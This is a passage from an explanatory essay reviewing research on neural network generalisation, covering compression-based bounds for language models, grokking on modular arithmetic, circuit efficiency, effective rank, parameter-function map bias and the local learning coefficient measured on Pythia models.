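where P is a projection fixed in advance. Training adjusts only w, so a receiver who already has the starting weights and P needs nothing else. LoRA alone left too much to describe, and its bounds on how often the model's top guess is wrong were vacuous.

The researchers also had to limit the loss, because the bound requires a maximum and a language model's loss becomes very large when it gives the right token a probability close to zero. They did this by smoothing the model's predictions, which means mixing in some chance of picking a token at random. With a 1% chance spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, for example, no token's probability falls below 2 in 10 million, and the loss can't exceed about 22 bits.

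These first bounds treated a whole document as one example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counted tokens instead, which provides far more examples but requires mathematics that allows each token to depend on the ones before it. It gave non-vacuous bounds for versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 with weights rounded to two bits. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) used four-bit rounding and concluded that larger models provably generalize better when model size and training data are in the best balance for a given amount of computation. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extended such bounds to a newer way of training language models.

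*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that bounds for a rounded or compressed model may not hold for the original. The compressed files of DeMoss and colleagues have the same limitation. A non-vacuous bound shows that there is a compressible language model that must generalise to some extent, but not that ordinary training generalises because it finds such models.

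### Counting straight pieces and small patterns

Other researchers have looked for signs of simplicity without producing a compressed file. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, estimated how many linear rules a network uses. They ran the network on 21 evenly spaced points along the straight line between two inputs. If the outputs also change in a straight line, one linear rule can serve both inputs; otherwise, the network treats them differently. The researchers scored every pair of inputs and converted the scores into an effective number of groups, called the linear mapping number. If the inputs fall into ten equal groups, each with one linear rule, the number is 10. For a fully linear network it is 1, whatever the size of its weights.

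Liu and colleagues applied it to three-layer networks that learned addition modulo 31, rearrangements of four objects, and digit-by-digit comparison of two five-digit binary numbers. In all three tasks, the number fell as the networks went from memorising to generalising, and it had a simpler relationship to the test loss than the weight norm did. This was true only when they measured from the first hidden layer to the output. At the embedding and the second hidden layer, the number levelled off early.

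A low number doesn't by itself show that a network has generalised, because an untrained network is also close to linear. The number can also rise after a network has generalised, as it did in the binary task, where the curve turned at 15 and at 20. Each digit has four possible pairs, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and a network that treats (0,1) and (1,0) alike needs only three rules per digit. Liu and colleagues suggest that their network moved between a solution with 15 rules (5 × 3) and one with 20 (5 × 4), but they didn't examine the mechanism. If they are right, the network became more complex by this measure without getting worse at the task.

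Bakhtiarifard and colleagues estimate the complexity of the weights themselves. They typically round each weight to eight bits and put all the leading bits in one grid, all the second bits in another, and so on. They cut each grid into squares of 4 × 4 bits and look up each distinct square in a table that records how often small Turing machines produce it. A square that many of these machines produce counts as simple. Repeats of a square add only the logarithm of the number of copies. They then divide the total by the same total for random weights.

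This method works on much larger networks. In Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, the estimate fell during training and kept falling after the loss had levelled off. In a small image classifier, the estimate rose when the network began to overfit. In a grokking experiment on arithmetic modulo 97, the network fitted its training data within a few passes, and its loss on unseen examples reached zero after about 1,000 passes. The estimate stayed high until then and fell afterwards, so here, too, the fall doesn't seem to have come before generalisation.

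These estimates are useful for comparisons, but not as actual numbers of bits. A grid of a billion bits contains 62.5 million squares, but there are only 65,536 different squares, so in random weights each appears about 950 times. Even if every different square had a table value of 50 bits, the estimate for the whole grid would be only about 4 million bits, although a billion random bits can't be compressed. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues analyse this saturation and show that their method still distinguishes ordered data from shuffled data. They also note that treating the eight grids as independent may overstate the complexity, because the grids could share information.

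In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to argue that simplification drives grokking. They trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 and sorted the weights in each layer into four equal groups by value, so that shrinking all the weights by the same factor would not affect the result. The complexity estimate stayed high during memorisation and dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as the network began to generalise. By the end, skipping the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 hardly affected accuracy. These observations show that simplification and generalisation happened together, but they would look much the same if the network generalised first and then shed the parts it no longer needed.

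### Why training might prefer the procedure

A preference for simple solutions would act throughout training, so it could cause grokking even if most of the measurable fall in complexity comes late. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-tested case for such a preference.

They assume that a network can contain two circuits that both fit the training data, one that memorises and one that generalises. Each circuit produces scores for the possible answers. Even after every training answer is correct, raising the right answer's score still lowers the training loss, so training makes the weights larger while weight decay shrinks them. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with a small weight norm.

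Suppose the generalising circuit has a norm of 3, the memorising circuit has a norm of 5, and each gives the right answer a score of 1. In a plain three-layer network, doubling all the weights multiplies both scores by eight and raises the norms to 6 and 10. The weight-decay penalties, which are proportional to half the squared norm, become 18 and 50. Training can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one, although both already answer every training question correctly.

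The generalising circuit must also be slower to learn, or there would be no delay. Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation where both circuits are fixed tables of answers and training adjusts only how strongly each one counts. The simulation showed grokking when the generalising table was more efficient and slower to learn. When the generalising table was less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables were learned equally fast, the test loss fell at once.

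The theory makes predictions because only the memorising circuit has to store each new example. Memorising should therefore become less efficient as the training set grows, and below some critical size it should be the more efficient of the two. Varma and colleagues tested this mainly on addition modulo 113, with one-layer transformers:

- They used random answers to produce networks that could only memorise. With more training examples, these networks needed larger norms to reach the same scores. Networks that used the trigonometric procedure needed the same norm whatever the number of examples.
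- They took networks that had generalised from the full table and continued training on a small part of it. Below a certain size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. The researchers call this ungrokking.
- The size at which this happened didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this, because changing the strength affects both circuits alike.
- They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six settled at a middling test accuracy, such as 83%, which suggests a mixture of both circuits.

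Ungrokking is the strongest evidence. If grokking were only a long search for the rule, a network that had found the rule would not lose it when training examples were removed. The networks saw no new examples that could have overwritten what they had learned. The result also shows that training does not always favor the procedure over the table, and that which one it favors depends on how many answers the table has to hold.

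However, efficiency isn't the same as description length, since networks can memorise rather than generalise even when the table is several times as long as the Python program. The theorem that links weight norm to Kolmogorov complexity doesn't cover these networks, which have no loops. Efficiency also varied widely between runs, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

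Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it depends on weight decay, since networks sometimes grok without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent has a similar effect, and that weight decay adds to it. Their experiments don't test this possibility. Varma and colleagues also don't explain why the generalising circuit is slower to learn. They expect a language model to have many circuits that vary widely in speed and efficiency, so the sharp change seen in modular addition may not occur.

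### Does falling rank come before generalisation?

Mehendale and Chopra asked whether compression causes grokking, using effective rank as their measure. They trained 30 transformers on addition modulo 97 and saved each one every 250 steps. All the networks that grokked had fitted their training data by step 250, but they reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Because of this spread, they could tell whether the fall in rank follows memorisation or generalisation.

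Weight decay lowers the effective rank whether or not the network ever generalises. It removes a thousandth of every weight at each step, so less than 2% of each starting weight remains by step 4,000. The starting weights are random and spread over all directions, so the effective rank falls as they shrink. Mehendale and Chopra therefore measured only the fall after step 4,000.

In the 29 networks that grokked, this later fall was steepest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, no matter how late that happened. The effective rank of the neurons' incoming weights fell by about 60%, compared with 15% to 23% in seven networks that memorised without generalising. The average times show, though, that the fall had begun earlier.

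| Event | Steps before (−) or after (+) 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| The loss using only the main frequencies is halfway down | −1,966 |
| The later fall in effective rank begins | −1,888 |
| The loss without the main frequencies is halfway up | −1,026 |
| Three of the four main matrices have made half of their reduction in directions | −960 to −740 |
| The fall in effective rank is steepest | +905 |

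The first row shows the trigonometric procedure forming, and the third shows the memorised solution disappearing. Rank begins to fall at about the same time as the procedure forms, so "compression follows generalisation" is too simple a description of the whole process. But in 28 of the 29 networks, test accuracy passed 10% before rank began to fall, so the first improvement on new examples didn't require a fall in rank.

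Timing alone can't establish cause, so Mehendale and Chopra also forced matrices to have low rank from the start. They wrote a matrix as a product of two thinner ones, which limits the number of directions. This form changes training even without a limit, so they compared each limited network with an unlimited one of the same form. Each cell in the table gives the number of runs out of five that grokked within 25,000 steps, followed by the average step at which those runs reached 95% test accuracy.

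| Directions allowed | Neurons' incoming weights | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, same form | 5 (14,100) | 5 (18,050) |
| 32 | 5 (14,350) | 1 (15,750) |
| 24 | 4 (16,312) | 4 (16,312) |
| 16 | 3 (16,417) | 0 |
| 8 | 1 (12,500) | 0 |

The finished procedure needs only about 13 directions in the neurons' incoming weights and eight in the embedding, so most of these limits were high enough to allow it. But the limits never made grokking more reliable, and they often prevented it. Grokking came earlier on average under some limits than without one, but those averages leave out the runs that failed. The results are also erratic, with five runs per setting. For example, a limit of 32 on the embedding did worse than a limit of 24, for no obvious reason.

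The comparison network matters most in a second set of experiments, on a network with one hidden layer. Writing its first matrix as a product, with no limit on rank, brought grokking forward from about step 12,500 to step 1,670. Limiting the rank to 64 delayed grokking to step 2,450, and limiting it to 32 delayed it to step 4,130. Without the comparison network, low rank would appear to make grokking several times faster, because both limited networks still grokked well before the ordinary one.

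DeMoss and colleagues report that their regularisation, which includes the effective-rank penalty, causes grokking. This doesn't contradict the experiments with limits, because the same networks also had weight decay, which was enough to produce grokking without the penalty.

Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking and not its cause. Their experiments are good evidence against the idea that a network generalises because its matrices have already lost most of their directions. They are weaker evidence about simplicity in general, because a matrix with fewer directions doesn't always have a shorter description. A matrix with a single direction can take 640 numbers to describe, at 32 bits each, while a matrix that copies its input unchanged uses every direction and can be described in one line. Limiting rank also restricts the route that training can take, and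 spare directions might help a network find the right ones even if it doesn't need them afterwards.

The results also fit the circuit efficiency explanation fairly well. If weight decay gradually removes a memorising circuit once a better one has formed, much of the fall in rank should come late. The simple network is harder to explain this way, because it grokked without weight decay, at about the same step as with it, and its weight norm grew late in training. Something other than weight decay would have to favour the procedure in that network.

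### When a count falls because the margin grows

Researchers often count the directions a network needs by deleting the weakest ones until test accuracy drops. Mehendale and Chopra warn that this count can fall even when the network still depends on just as many directions.

Accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest score. Suppose the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 4, and deleting a direction lowers the first score by 0.6 and raises the second by 0.6. The wrong answer then scores higher, 4.6 to 4.4, so the direction counts as necessary. If training later lowers the wrong answer's score to 1, the same deletion leaves the right answer well ahead, and the direction no longer counts as necessary, even though deleting it still changes both scores by 0.6.

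This happened in the simple network. Between steps 12,500 and 20,000, the number of directions needed to keep 99% of its test accuracy fell from about 110 to 65, out of 128, while the typical margin between the right answer and the best wrong one rose from 0.105 to 0.470. The number needed to keep the scores themselves within 10% was about 122 both before generalisation and at step 20,000. The accuracy-based count later rose again to 89, so it isn't a fixed property of the learned solution. In the transformers, the score-based count also fell, which makes the narrowing there much more convincing.

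Counts based on loss may have a milder form of the same problem. When a network is very confident, its loss is close to zero, and its scores can change a lot before the loss rises by 1. Part of the fall in complexity that DeMoss and colleagues measured could therefore reflect growing confidence on the training data. Memorising networks are also confident about their training data, so the effect may be small. Measuring the change in the scores as well as the loss would show how large it is.

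### Two speeds of learning

Circuit efficiency explains why a network might end up with the procedure, but grokking also requires it to memorise first. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye measured when that happens. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half the modular division problems, with ten prime moduli from 97 to 139.

Having room to store all the training answers isn't enough to make a network grok. For division modulo 113, those answers take about 43,300 bits. Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per weight for their networks, so a network with about 55,000 weights should be able to hold them. Networks somewhat larger than this still generalised without any delay.

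Song and Ye then compared how fast networks memorise and generalise. They counted the passes a network needed to fit the same amount of random data, and the passes it needed to reach 99% accuracy on unseen division problems. Small networks generalised faster than they memorised. Larger networks did both faster, but memorising sped up more, and beyond a certain size memorising was faster than generalising.

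The time to memorise depends mainly on the share f of the network's capacity that the data would fill. Over the range they tested, it was roughly

12 × e^(11.1 × f) passes.

Memorising takes about 3,100 passes when the data would fill half of the network's capacity, and about 37 when it would fill a tenth. Doubling the network's size halves this fraction, f. If f drops from 0.4 to 0.2, memorising becomes about nine times as fast, but generalising becomes only about twice as fast.

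Across the ten primes, the size at which the two speeds were equal closely tracked the size at which every run showed a delay (rank correlation 0.988), but the predicted sizes were typically about 48% too large. This error also varied with the training settings, so the method must be recalibrated for each set-up. The measured time to generalise may include some time spent memorising, which Song and Ye couldn't separate out.

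This account concerns the order in which the solutions appear and doesn't use the complexity of the procedure. The smaller networks found the rule without memorising the whole training set, so a network doesn't have to memorise it all before finding the rule. The account doesn't explain why a larger network stops using a table that already fits its data, so it complements the circuit efficiency explanation more than it competes with it.

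Song and Ye also used their formulas to predict that, for primes above about 168, no size of network would grok in every run. A larger prime brings more training examples, which slows memorising and speeds up generalising. At 193, 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried grokked in every run. They found five exceptions to the prediction, at 173, 181 and 191, all within its wide margin of error of 149 to 193.

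## Parameter volume as a measure of description length

Weight norms, ranks and compressed files all describe one setting of a network's weights. We can also ask how many settings would implement the same solution, as Lucius did in the debate about Solomonoff induction. By that measure, a solution that takes up a fraction v of all possible settings has a description length of −log₂ v bits, so one that takes up 1/1,024 of them has a description length of 10 bits.

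For a single neuron, we can count the parameter settings that produce each function by hand. Suppose the neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" if their weighted sum plus a constant (the bias) is positive. Each weight can be −2, 0 or 2, and the bias can be −3, −1, 1 or 3, which makes 36 settings. Twelve settings always output "yes", twelve always output "no", and the other twelve each compute a different function, such as "both inputs are 1". Always outputting "yes" takes up a third of the settings, so its description length is about 1.6 bits, while "both inputs are 1" takes up only one of the 36, so its description length is about 5.2 bits.

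No setting of this neuron's parameters lets it detect whether exactly one input is on, so the description length of that function is infinite for this neuron, though it is finite for a network with a hidden layer. Description length measured by parameter volume therefore depends on the architecture, much as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language.

### Sampling random networks

*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* describes the same exercise for a neuron with seven inputs. The researchers tried all 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) settings. Larger networks have too many settings to try them all, but we can draw weights at random and count how often each function appears.

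In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ such lists. If all of them were equally likely, each would have a description length of 128 bits, and even billions of samples would almost certainly not repeat a function.

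Some functions came up again and again. The probability of the rth most common function was close to 1/(88.7 × r). By this formula, the most common function takes about 6.5 bits to describe and the thousandth about 16.4. The frequent functions were all simple by the researchers' estimate. Drawing the weights from different distributions hardly changed the relationship between rank and probability.

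The samples cover only the shorter description lengths. A function that appears once in 100 million samples gets an estimated probability of one in 100 million, or 27 bits, even if its true description length is 120 bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues removed such functions from their plots of complexity. They also estimate that probabilities vary over 39 orders of magnitude, but this assumes that the rule holds far beyond the range they sampled.

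### Why common functions should be simple

If random weights produce a function with a probability of 1/1,024, then anyone who knows the network and how the weights are drawn can devise a code in which that function takes about ten bits. A complete description needs these ten bits plus a description of the network and the sampling method, which takes some number of bits c. The function's Kolmogorov complexity K can't be much greater than this total, so

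K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + c, or equivalently P(f) ≤ 2^(c − K(f)),

where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f. A function whose complexity exceeds c by 100 bits can therefore have a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Since nobody can calculate K, Valle Pérez and colleagues use a bound with an estimate K̃ in its place:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a × K̃(f) + b).

The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. According to *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, researchers can often fit them from a few samples, and the same pattern appears in systems as different as protein structures and models of financial markets.

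The bound rules out functions that are both complex and common, but a simple function can still be rare. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that the theory shows what form a network's bias toward some functions would take, but doesn't prove that the bias exists. The theory also requires the network's description to be much shorter than the functions', which is true only with many inputs. With seven inputs, we can describe any function by listing its 128 answers, and a description of the network and the sampling method would almost certainly be longer. The evidence that this small network is biased toward simple functions therefore comes from the samples rather than the theory.

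### The Lempel–Ziv estimate

To estimate a function's complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues write its answers as a string of 128 bits, with the inputs in numerical order. A method by Lempel and Ziv cuts the string into words, each of which is the shortest stretch that hasn't occurred before. The estimate is

K̃ = log₂ n × (number of words reading forwards + number reading backwards) / 2,

where n is the length of the string, so each word counts for seven bits here. A string of identical answers gets seven bits in total.

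For example, a function that copies the last input produces the string 010101 and so on. The first word is 0, the second is 1, and everything after that repeats what came before, so it forms a single third word. Reading the string backwards also gives three words, and the estimate is 21 bits. A string without repetitions contains many more words.

However, the order of the inputs isn't part of the function. If we listed them in a random order, the same function's answers would look patternless, and its estimate would be several times as high. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that this effect is negligible for simple orders such as numerical order.

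The method also recognises only repetition. A short program can print the digits of π, but their Lempel–Ziv estimate is as high as that of random digits. The researchers' networks did better than guessing on some functions with the highest possible estimate, so these functions probably had some structure that the estimate missed.

Neither problem seems to account for the main result. The frequent functions also had low complexity by other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and how often changing one input changes the output. Among functions that output equal numbers of 0s and 1s, the network still generalised better on those with lower complexity estimates, so the result was not just due to frequent functions giving nearly the same output for every input.

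### Weakening the preference

A preference for simple functions could be a side effect of something else that makes networks generalise. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, looked for a way to change the preference without changing the architecture. They used networks with ten layers of 40 neurons and the tanh activation function, where drawing the starting weights from a wider range makes complex functions more common.

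The researchers trained networks with either a narrow spread of weights (a standard deviation of 1) or a wide one (8) on 64 of the 128 inputs, then tested them on the other 64. Choosing at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training answers does no better than guessing. The networks with the narrow spread made far fewer errors than those with the wide spread when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

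The wide networks were still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that their simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. By our calculation, such a function has a description length of about 45 bits, compared with 128 for the average one. But this bias was too weak to outweigh the large number of complex functions.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability, the two effects cancel, and random weights are about equally likely to produce a function at each level of complexity. The narrow networks came close to this. If instead it takes two extra bits to halve the probability, then between 40 and 60 bits the number of functions grows by a factor of about a million, while the probability of each falls by a factor of only about a thousand. Random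 weights are then about a thousand times as likely to produce some 60-bit function as some 40-bit one.

Mingard and colleagues also tried discarding every function above a chosen complexity. Raising this limit above the target's complexity led to more errors for the wide networks but made little difference for the narrow ones, which seldom produced complex functions anyway.

In the study's *Peer Review File*, one referee objected that the networks were far too small and unrealistic to support claims about deep learning. Mingard and colleagues replied that very large networks gave similar results, and that even their small network could easily overfit, which was the puzzle they wanted to explain. Another referee questioned how much the study added to existing theory about infinitely wide networks, but recommended publication after revisions.

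The study's preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), also includes tests on handwritten digits and small photographs. Networks with more widely spread starting weights again learned more complex functions and made more errors. These tests used a different complexity measure, based on how many inputs are near a boundary between answers, and the networks were too large for a full comparison with the theory.

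The experiment also shows that a function's description length, as measured by parameter volume, depends on the distribution we draw the weights from as well as the architecture. No distribution is obviously the right one, and Musat doubts that distributions over weights match a preference for short programs in general.

### Random weights and trained weights

Volume matters for training only if training tends to find solutions roughly in proportion to their volume.

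If training is as likely to find a function as random sampling of weights that fit the data, we can predict the outcome from how common each function is among random weights and the chance that it fits the training data by luck. For a function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs, the chance of fitting n random examples is (1 − ε)^n. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits them all about once in 850 cases. To be as likely an outcome as the right function, it must be about 850 times as common among random weights, which corresponds to a description roughly ten bits shorter. Mingard and colleagues made such predictions for whole groups of functions with the same complexity, and the predictions matched the trained networks well.

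Training doesn't find each function exactly as often as random sampling does. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on 118 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 1,024 ways to answer the other ten, and compared how often training and sampling would find each function. The agreement was close when they assumed one spread of sampled weights, and significantly worse when they assumed a smaller spread. Ordinary gradient descent often failed to fit the training data in this small network, so both groups of researchers used a variant that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong. Mingard and colleagues accept that the training algorithm may add useful biases of its own.

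Under the same assumption about training, volume also gives a guarantee about errors. If v is the share of random weight settings that answer all n training examples correctly, then with probability at least 1 − δ

−ln(1 − error) ≤ [ln(1/v) + ln(2n/δ)] / (n − 1).

The error here is the average over all the settings that fit. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the bound on 10,000 images sorted into two groups, estimating v from a formula for infinitely wide networks. One network's error rate was 2.3% for handwritten digits, where the bound was 13.4%, and 32.0% for photographs, where the bound was 48.5%. Working backwards from the bounds, we find that fitting the digits takes about 2,000 bits of volume, compared with 10,000 bits to list the answers. Fitting the photographs takes about 9,500, so the network's bias helps much less there.

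### Degenerate directions

Random sampling can't find a solution with a description length of 2,000 bits, let alone millions. For large networks, researchers instead start from the trained weights and measure how much they can change before the loss rises.

In the first section's example of a rescaled neuron, only the product of the incoming weight w₁ and the outgoing weight w₂ matters. If the correct output is the input itself, the product has to be 1. The settings that work, such as (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), lie on a curve. Moving along the curve doesn't change the loss, so that direction is called degenerate. Moving off the curve raises the loss, so only one of the two dimensions is constrained.

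If the right answer is always 0, then either weight can be zero while the other takes any value. The solutions now form two lines that cross where both weights are zero. Near the crossing, more of the surrounding weight settings give almost the right answer than elsewhere along the lines.

To compare different cases, suppose both weights lie between −1 and 1. The table shows the share of this square where the loss stays within a given tolerance, and the corresponding description length in bits.

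| Loss | Share within 0.01 | Bits | Share within 0.0001 | Bits | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² (both weights matter) | 0.79% | 7.0 | 0.0079% | 13.6 | 1 |
| w₁² (only one matters) | 10% | 3.3 | 1% | 6.6 | 1/2 |
| (w₁ × w₂)² (only the product matters) | 33% | 1.6 | 5.6% | 4.2 | 1/2 |
| (w₁ × w₂²)² | 53% | 0.9 | 19% | 2.4 | 1/4 |

All four rows have two weights, but the number of bits that a stricter tolerance adds varies widely. The last column describes this growth.

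### The local learning coefficient

For a small tolerance ε, the volume V of the weights that keep the loss within ε of its value at the trained weights follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m − 1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced it as a local version of a quantity from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which studies statistical models with degenerate directions. The multiplicity m is 1 in the simplest cases and 2 in the third row of the table, where two lines of solutions cross. Because m is higher, the share in the third row falls by a factor of about 6, compared with 10 in the second row, even though λ is the same.

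*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains the coefficient, λ, as about the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. Without degenerate directions, λ is half the number of weights.

Unlike a weight norm, the LLC doesn't change when we rescale a neuron. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have a λ of 1/2. The second setting lies in a part of the valley that is narrower by a factor of about seven. This changes the constant c and adds nearly three bits at any fixed tolerance, but it doesn't affect the LLC. Two networks with the same LLC can therefore need different numbers of bits at a given tolerance.

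The result can also depend on the size of the neighbourhood. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that a larger neighbourhood can never raise the LLC, because the most degenerate point in it determines the exponent. In the last row of the table, λ is 1/2 in a small neighbourhood around w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1, but falls to 1/4 if the neighbourhood extends as far as w₂ = 0.

### A code based on volume

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), a theorem connects this exponent to minimum description length. It concerns two-part messages like the one Alice sends Bob. Compared with a code based on the true probabilities, the best available without a model to send, the extra length of the message is

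λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded,

where n is the number of examples and λ and m describe how closely the network's settings surround the true probabilities. The theorem states that a code with this extra length exists.

Alice and Bob agree on the network and on a finite list of models such that every possible model is within a tolerance ε of one on the list. If a share v of the weight settings produce a listed model to within this tolerance, its code has length −log v. Alice then finds the model that best fits her data and sends the code for the closest model on the list.

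The best tolerance is about 1/n. A model that is off by ε adds about n × ε bits over the whole data set, so with ε = 1/n this addition stays the same however much data there is. A looser tolerance makes the data part too long, and a stricter one uses bits to separate models that can't be distinguished using the data. Substituting ε = 1/n into the volume law gives the formula.

With a million examples, log₂ n is about 20. A model with 1,000 weights and no degenerate directions has a λ of 500 and needs about 10,000 bits. If degeneracy reduces λ to 50, the model needs about 1,000 bits. Doubling the data adds λ bits, and a multiplicity of 2 subtracts only about four bits.

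The best solution can therefore change as the data grow. Suppose one solution has a λ of 100 and another has a λ of 1,000 but saves 0.01 bits on every example. The simpler one gives the shorter message up to about 1.9 million examples, and the more complex one does after that. Urdshals and colleagues say that theory explains such switches for Bayesian learning, which weighs all parameter settings by how well they fit, but that only experiments support them for gradient descent.

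The theorem assumes that some setting of the network matches the true probabilities exactly and that the examples are independent. Neighbouring words in a text are not independent, so Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each long chunk of text as one example. The theorem also describes what happens as n grows, and the remainder, though bounded, could be large for a network with billions of weights.

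### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues then tested whether language models with a higher LLC are harder to compress. They used nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, saved at various points between training steps 2,000 and 90,000.

Their main method was to limit the weights to a range, divide it into equal intervals, and round every weight to the nearest allowed value. For each model, they looked for the smallest number of intervals that raised the loss by no more than 0.5, using the range that raised it least. They picked 0.5 because the loss began to rise sharply around there. Other tolerances gave similar curves.

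To estimate the LLC, they let the weights wander at random around their trained values while the loss and a spring-like penalty pulled them back. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the trained weights),

where nβ sets how strongly the loss pulls. In a simple bowl-shaped loss, every direction adds 1/2 to the estimate. Degenerate directions add less because moving along them costs little.

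In every model, the number of intervals rose nearly linearly with the estimated LLC over a long stretch of training, with R² values of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect line). These fits exclude the saved models outside the linear stretch. A cruder method that always used the full range of the weights gave worse fits.

The other compression methods gave weaker results:

- Reducing the rank of the weight matrices generally became harder as the LLC rose, but the curve for the largest model levelled off late in training.
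- Models with a higher LLC generally tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. With the same amount of noise for all weights, the pattern was more complicated, probably because the weights changed in size during training.
- Removing attention heads at random and retraining gave such jagged curves that the researchers didn't compare them with the LLC.

The linear fits are weaker evidence of a link between the LLC and the number of intervals than their R² values suggest, because both quantities rose steadily during training. Any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will be strongly correlated. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the number of intervals against the training step gives similar curves.

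The lines also don't quite match the theory. By the researchers' informal argument, the number of bits per weight should grow in proportion to the LLC:

bits per weight ≈ (λ / number of weights) × log₂(1/ε).

The number of bits is the logarithm of the number of intervals, so going from 16 intervals to 32 adds only one bit. If the number of bits grows linearly, the number of intervals should grow exponentially, but in the experiments the number of intervals grew linearly. Linear and exponential growth are hard to tell apart over a short range.

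The sizes are much further off. The estimated LLCs are in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. With an LLC of 500, a tolerance of 0.5 and 6.9 billion weights, the formula gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, whereas rounding each weight to one of just two values takes one bit. Rounding every weight equally finely wastes bits, and the formula leaves out constants, which could explain some of the gap, but the estimates may also be far too low. The experiments support using the LLC to compare stages of one model's training, but not to count the bits in the model.

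A rising LLC also conflicts with Bakhtiarifard and colleagues' estimate of complexity, which fell during the training of Pythia-1B, a model from the same family. The two can move in opposite directions because they measure different things. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues' method assigns high complexity to random starting weights, which have no pattern. But an untrained network would do no worse with other random weights, so its solution has a short description when measured by volume. As the network learns, its weights can become more regular and also need more precise values.

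### Estimates that nobody can check

Mathematicians have worked out the true LLC for some simple networks, such as those that only multiply their input by a series of matrices, and the estimates come close to it. Nobody knows the true value for a large transformer. Urdshals and colleagues call the values they found for Pythia unrealistic and warn that estimates may be systematically biased.

In practice, LLC estimates depend on the setting nβ, though in theory they shouldn't, and the value of β that theory recommends made them unstable. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30. By the formula, an estimate of 100 then means that the loss rose by about 3.3 on average as the weights varied during sampling. The LLC is defined by a law about very small rises in the loss, so the estimate may describe a much wider region than the definition does. The researchers therefore compared estimates only within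 one model, always with the same settings.

We can estimate the volume itself instead of its exponent. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) does this with few samples, whereas the LLC estimate needs a long random walk. It can also count weights as equivalent based on how similar their outputs are, not only their loss, so the network doesn't have to be at a minimum of the loss. The result is closer to a number of bits, but it still depends on the chosen tolerance and on the distribution we draw the weights from.

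### Volume and mechanism

Even if we knew the volume exactly, we wouldn't know how a network gets its answers. The sampling experiments group weights by the function they compute, so if we sampled networks that add modulo 113, those that store the full table and those that use waves would count towards the same total. The most common mechanism would contribute most to that total, but we would have to look inside the networks to identify it.

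The local version starts from one network and its mechanism, but it measures only how tightly the loss constrains the nearby weights. A table and a procedure that are equally constrained have the same LLC. There is also no sharp boundary between one mechanism and another, so the region around a trained network may include mixtures of both. If the LLC falls during grokking, the network has found a solution with more freedom in its weights. Researchers still need to examine the weights and run ablations to learn that this solution consists of five waves.
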